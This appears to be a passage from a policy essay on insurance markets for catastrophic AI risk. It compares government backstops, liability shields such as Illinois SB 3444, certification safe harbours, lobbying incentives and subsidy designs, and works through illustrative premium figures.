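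A government promise to cover a frontier developer's losses above $10 billion would displace almost no private insurance today, because insurers might offer such a developer only a few hundred million dollars. A promise starting at $500 million would also do little harm to today's insurers, but it could prevent the proposed market in AI catastrophe bonds from starting, because developers would have less reason to pay investors for cover they already had. Outsiders would then have no bond price, which might have reacted to a worrying incident within a day.

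CSIS recommends a layered scheme, with rough figures taken from the July report led by AIUC. Private insurers would cover about $500 million, an industry fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would cover anything beyond that. CSIS prefers this to a copy of the terrorism insurance programme, TRIA, which the AIUC-led report criticises as a subsidy in practice and a source of moral hazard. Under the layered scheme, developers would still pay for a large disaster. But if they paid into the fund only afterwards, as nuclear operators do, the middle layer would have no price before a disaster. CSIS also wants Congress to wait for loss data before starting the federal layer, because Congress could not set sensible limits without that data.

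Legislators may not have that much time. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 2001 and pulled back from terrorism cover. Major construction projects stalled, because banks often require such cover before they lend, and the government had to step in. Trout thinks an AI catastrophe could have a similar effect if insurers suddenly excluded AI. A government writing a scheme in an emergency has a strong reason to make cover available quickly and little time to work out what it should cost. Subsidies that start this way can last, as TRIA has for more than 20 years.

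The Chinese state can influence the price of AI insurance without passing a law because it controls some of the largest insurers. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. They named AI as a priority and called for a national system of reserves to support specialised cover. CSIS reports that premiums for technology insurance grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7.4% for the whole industry. This growth could mean that more companies are buying cover at a fair price, or that state-controlled insurers are selling it too cheaply to help a favoured industry. People outside the insurers can't easily tell which, because they would need to compare premiums with expected claims.

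### Limits on what victims can claim

A liability insurer pays only what a court could make its client pay, so legislators can cut the premium by cutting the client's liability. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have done this for the worst disasters. According to Fortune (2026), frontier developers would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage. The protection would extend to cases where AI helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer would lose the protection by causing the harm intentionally or recklessly, or by failing to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026), but not by ordinary carelessness.

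Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of property damage and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion, and would be liable for all of it. At an 8% cost of capital, full cover costs $843 million a year. Under a rule like the one in SB 3444, the insurer would no longer have to cover the $10 billion loss, and the premium would drop to $46 million even though the developer's systems were just as dangerous.

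Under a liability shield, the $46 million would be the correct price for the remaining cover, so the insurer would make its normal profit and have no reason to leave. No public plan would grow, and no company would complain to a regulator. When Florida and California held premiums down, insurers left, public plans grew and companies complained, and people could learn from these signs of trouble. A shield would lower the price just as effectively without producing any of them. The losses would fall on the victims, who see no premium for the risk they bear.

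The threshold would also give developers the least reason to spend money on preventing the largest disasters. A developer that carelessly caused $900 million of damage could owe the whole sum, while one that caused $1.1 billion might owe nothing.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its representative told Fortune that a good law should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". According to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, the governor of Illinois signed a different law in July that requires outside audits and that both companies had endorsed.

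Other bills would give developers some protection from liability if they obtained a safety certificate. Under Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August 2026, a court would presume that a developer with a certificate was not liable for the kind of harm the certificate covered. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had acted with intent, misled the certifier or hidden a serious risk. A similar bill in California, SB 813, failed. Weil objects that this protection gives developers a reason to do what earns the certificate but removes their reason to do more. A certificate would also lower the premium by the same amount whether it made the developer safer or only harder to sue.

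Liability limits can be part of a fair exchange. Nuclear operators' liability is capped, but in return victims can claim from about $16 billion. SB 3444 would have offered published reports but no money to victims of the worst disasters.

Some limits on liability might improve the information insurers use to set premiums. According to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), White House officials urged federal agencies in November 2026 to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. This concerns agency penalties and would not stop victims from suing. Under a similar arrangement in aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of near-misses a year to a NASA-run system, partly because it removes their names and reporting gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS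 wants a similar database for AI. Insurers would benefit only if the reports reached them, and companies could still stay silent about the incidents most likely to lead to lawsuits.

Some politicians are also pushing for more liability. In September a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Laws imposing that liability would raise premiums, or lead more insurers to exclude AI if they could not predict what courts would award.

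### Who would lobby

Economists such as George Stigler and Sam Peltzman explained regulation as a contest between interest groups, and Grace applies the idea to insurance. Homeowners are numerous, they vote, and they get a bill every year that they can blame on someone. In California they also elect the commissioner who approves the rates. Politicians see the lower premiums from rate suppression at once, while insurers leave later and for several possible reasons.

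Frontier developers have plenty of money but few votes, and a rate cap would do little for them because insurers would stop selling and the developers would still owe damages. A liability shield removes the obligation to pay, even for a developer without insurance. Developers therefore have more reason to lobby legislators about liability than insurance commissioners about rates, and some have done so. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, by Winshell (2025), reports that technology industry lobbying weakened S.B. 53, the state's 2025 safety law, which lost liability provisions before it reached the governor. But the companies don't always agree, as the dispute over SB 3444 showed.

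The firms that use AI are more like homeowners, since there are many in every district and few could survive a large uninsured claim. If customers began to demand proof of AI cover and insurers charged a great deal for it, small firms would have reason to complain to state politicians. They could also argue, as homeowners can't, that cheap cover would help the country adopt AI. CSIS already warns that many businesses will treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal, and contrasts American insurers' withdrawal with China's support for AI cover. It does not ask for price limits, but others could use the same argument to demand them.

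Insurers would oppose rate caps on AI cover and probably welcome a free public backstop, which would let them sell more while taxpayers bore the worst losses. But insurers sometimes oppose open markets. By 2005, companies that operated only in Massachusetts had about 70% of the state's car insurance market, and some opposed ending state-set prices because they feared national rivals. Insurers in a compulsory AI pool might one day defend it for the same reason.

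Politicians still promise lower premiums. In the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump promised to halve the cost of car insurance, which a president has no power to do, as the R Street Institute points out. But the Illinois House recently rejected a bill that would have let the state regulate home insurance rates. Voters who worry about AI may also prefer that developers pay a lot for insurance. Price limits are therefore most likely to target the policies of small firms, and the most likely help for developers is a limit on liability.

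### Prices that competition holds down

Shearer thinks leaving prices to the market is dangerous too. Before states regulated rates, new insurers would undercut established ones and grow quickly, then go bankrupt after a major disaster without paying their customers. Lawmakers at the time called this ruinous competition. Shearer's modern example is American International Group (AIG), which sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. AIG charged too little, won a large share of the market, and collapsed when the claims arrived together in 2008, leading to a $180 billion bailout.

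This closely resembles the danger with a shared AI model, because many defaults had a common cause and the years before them were profitable. In the earlier example of partly shared risk, an insurer that ignored the shared failure would charge $106 million, while one able to pay every client would charge $833 million. In almost every year clients would notice no difference, so most would probably choose the cheaper insurer. Competition could then hold the price at about an eighth of the full cost, even without political pressure.

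AIG's swaps were outside insurance rate regulation, as is much of the cover for AI. The case shows what can happen without such regulation, but not that competition ruins regulated insurers. There is little sign of a price war over AI catastrophe cover at the moment, because hardly anyone sells it. The largest underpricing today is in ordinary policies that cover AI by default, and it comes from inattention rather than competition. A long run without a disaster could lead insurers to compete on price, especially if capital stays as cheap as it was in 2026.

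Rate review could in principle stop such price cuts, since the law forbids inadequate rates as well as excessive ones. The regulator would need its own estimate of the risk, and would have to insist on a high price while every client asked for a low one. Shearer's other proposals would make this harder. Shearer wants commissioners to deny rate increases, and wants a minimum loss ratio, which works as a maximum price. Shearer also wants states to restrict insurers from leaving. California's ban on dropping customers led some insurers to stop accepting new ones, and a similar rule for AI would give insurers a reason not to start selling cover.

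Shearer argues that premiums are too high, partly because the industry's average loss ratio fell from about 80% in 1980–2000 to 72.7% in 2014–2024, and estimates the excess at more than $100 billion a year. Some of the drop may be due to interest rates, which were much higher in the earlier period and let insurers earn more by investing premiums. Even if Shearer is right about the total, insurers could charge too much for car insurance and too little for disaster insurance in the same year, and an industry-wide loss ratio would not show either.

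### Help that leaves the price alone

Legislators could help AI companies with a fixed payment, as a state could help the owner of the hypothetical house. Suppose a start-up must buy $2 billion of cover for $200 million a year, and the government wants it to pay only $74 million. The start-up could adopt a safety measure that would cut the full premium by $10 million. The table compares three kinds of help.

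| Form of help | Start-up pays now | Pays after the safety measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of $126 million from the government | $74 million | $64 million | $10 million |
| Government pays 63% of the premium | $74 million | $70.3 million | $3.7 million |
| Cap of $74 million on the premium | $74 million | $74 million | Nothing |

The middle row uses the proportions of federal crop insurance, in which farmers pay 37% of the premium and taxpayers pay the rest. R Street lists the programme among its examples of failed price controls, but outsiders can still see the full premium, as they can with a fixed payment. Any of the three would also help more companies build powerful AI. Trout's disaster fee involves no discount, since developers would get money back only as support for safety research.

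Trout also recommends giving a public insurance programme an expiry date, so it does not outlast its purpose. Expiry dates are a weak safeguard on their own. Florida extended the rate freeze at Citizens twice, and Congress has kept extending TRIA.

Any subsidy should be as visible as the fee on South Carolina's bills. The government could publish the full premium, what the developer paid, and who covered the difference. Hidden cover should be made visible too. From 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to state in each policy whether cyber losses were covered or excluded, and CSIS wants regulators to set a deadline for insurers to do the same for AI. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, so some firms would lose cover they had been getting for nothing. But those firms would know they had lost it, and any that still wanted cover would have to ask for a price.

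Weil's proposal that insurers disclose their risk assessments would go furthest to protect the warning that premiums give about risk, because a limit on premiums would not change the published estimates. Politicians could put pressure on the estimates too, but Florida gives some reason for hope. In 2007, the year it forced premiums down, the state also built its own hurricane model, which according to Grace produced higher rates than the private ones. Modellers can test a hurricane model against a century of storms, but a model of AI catastrophe risk would have no such record, so people would have to judge its estimates mainly by who made them and what those people stood to lose by being wrong.
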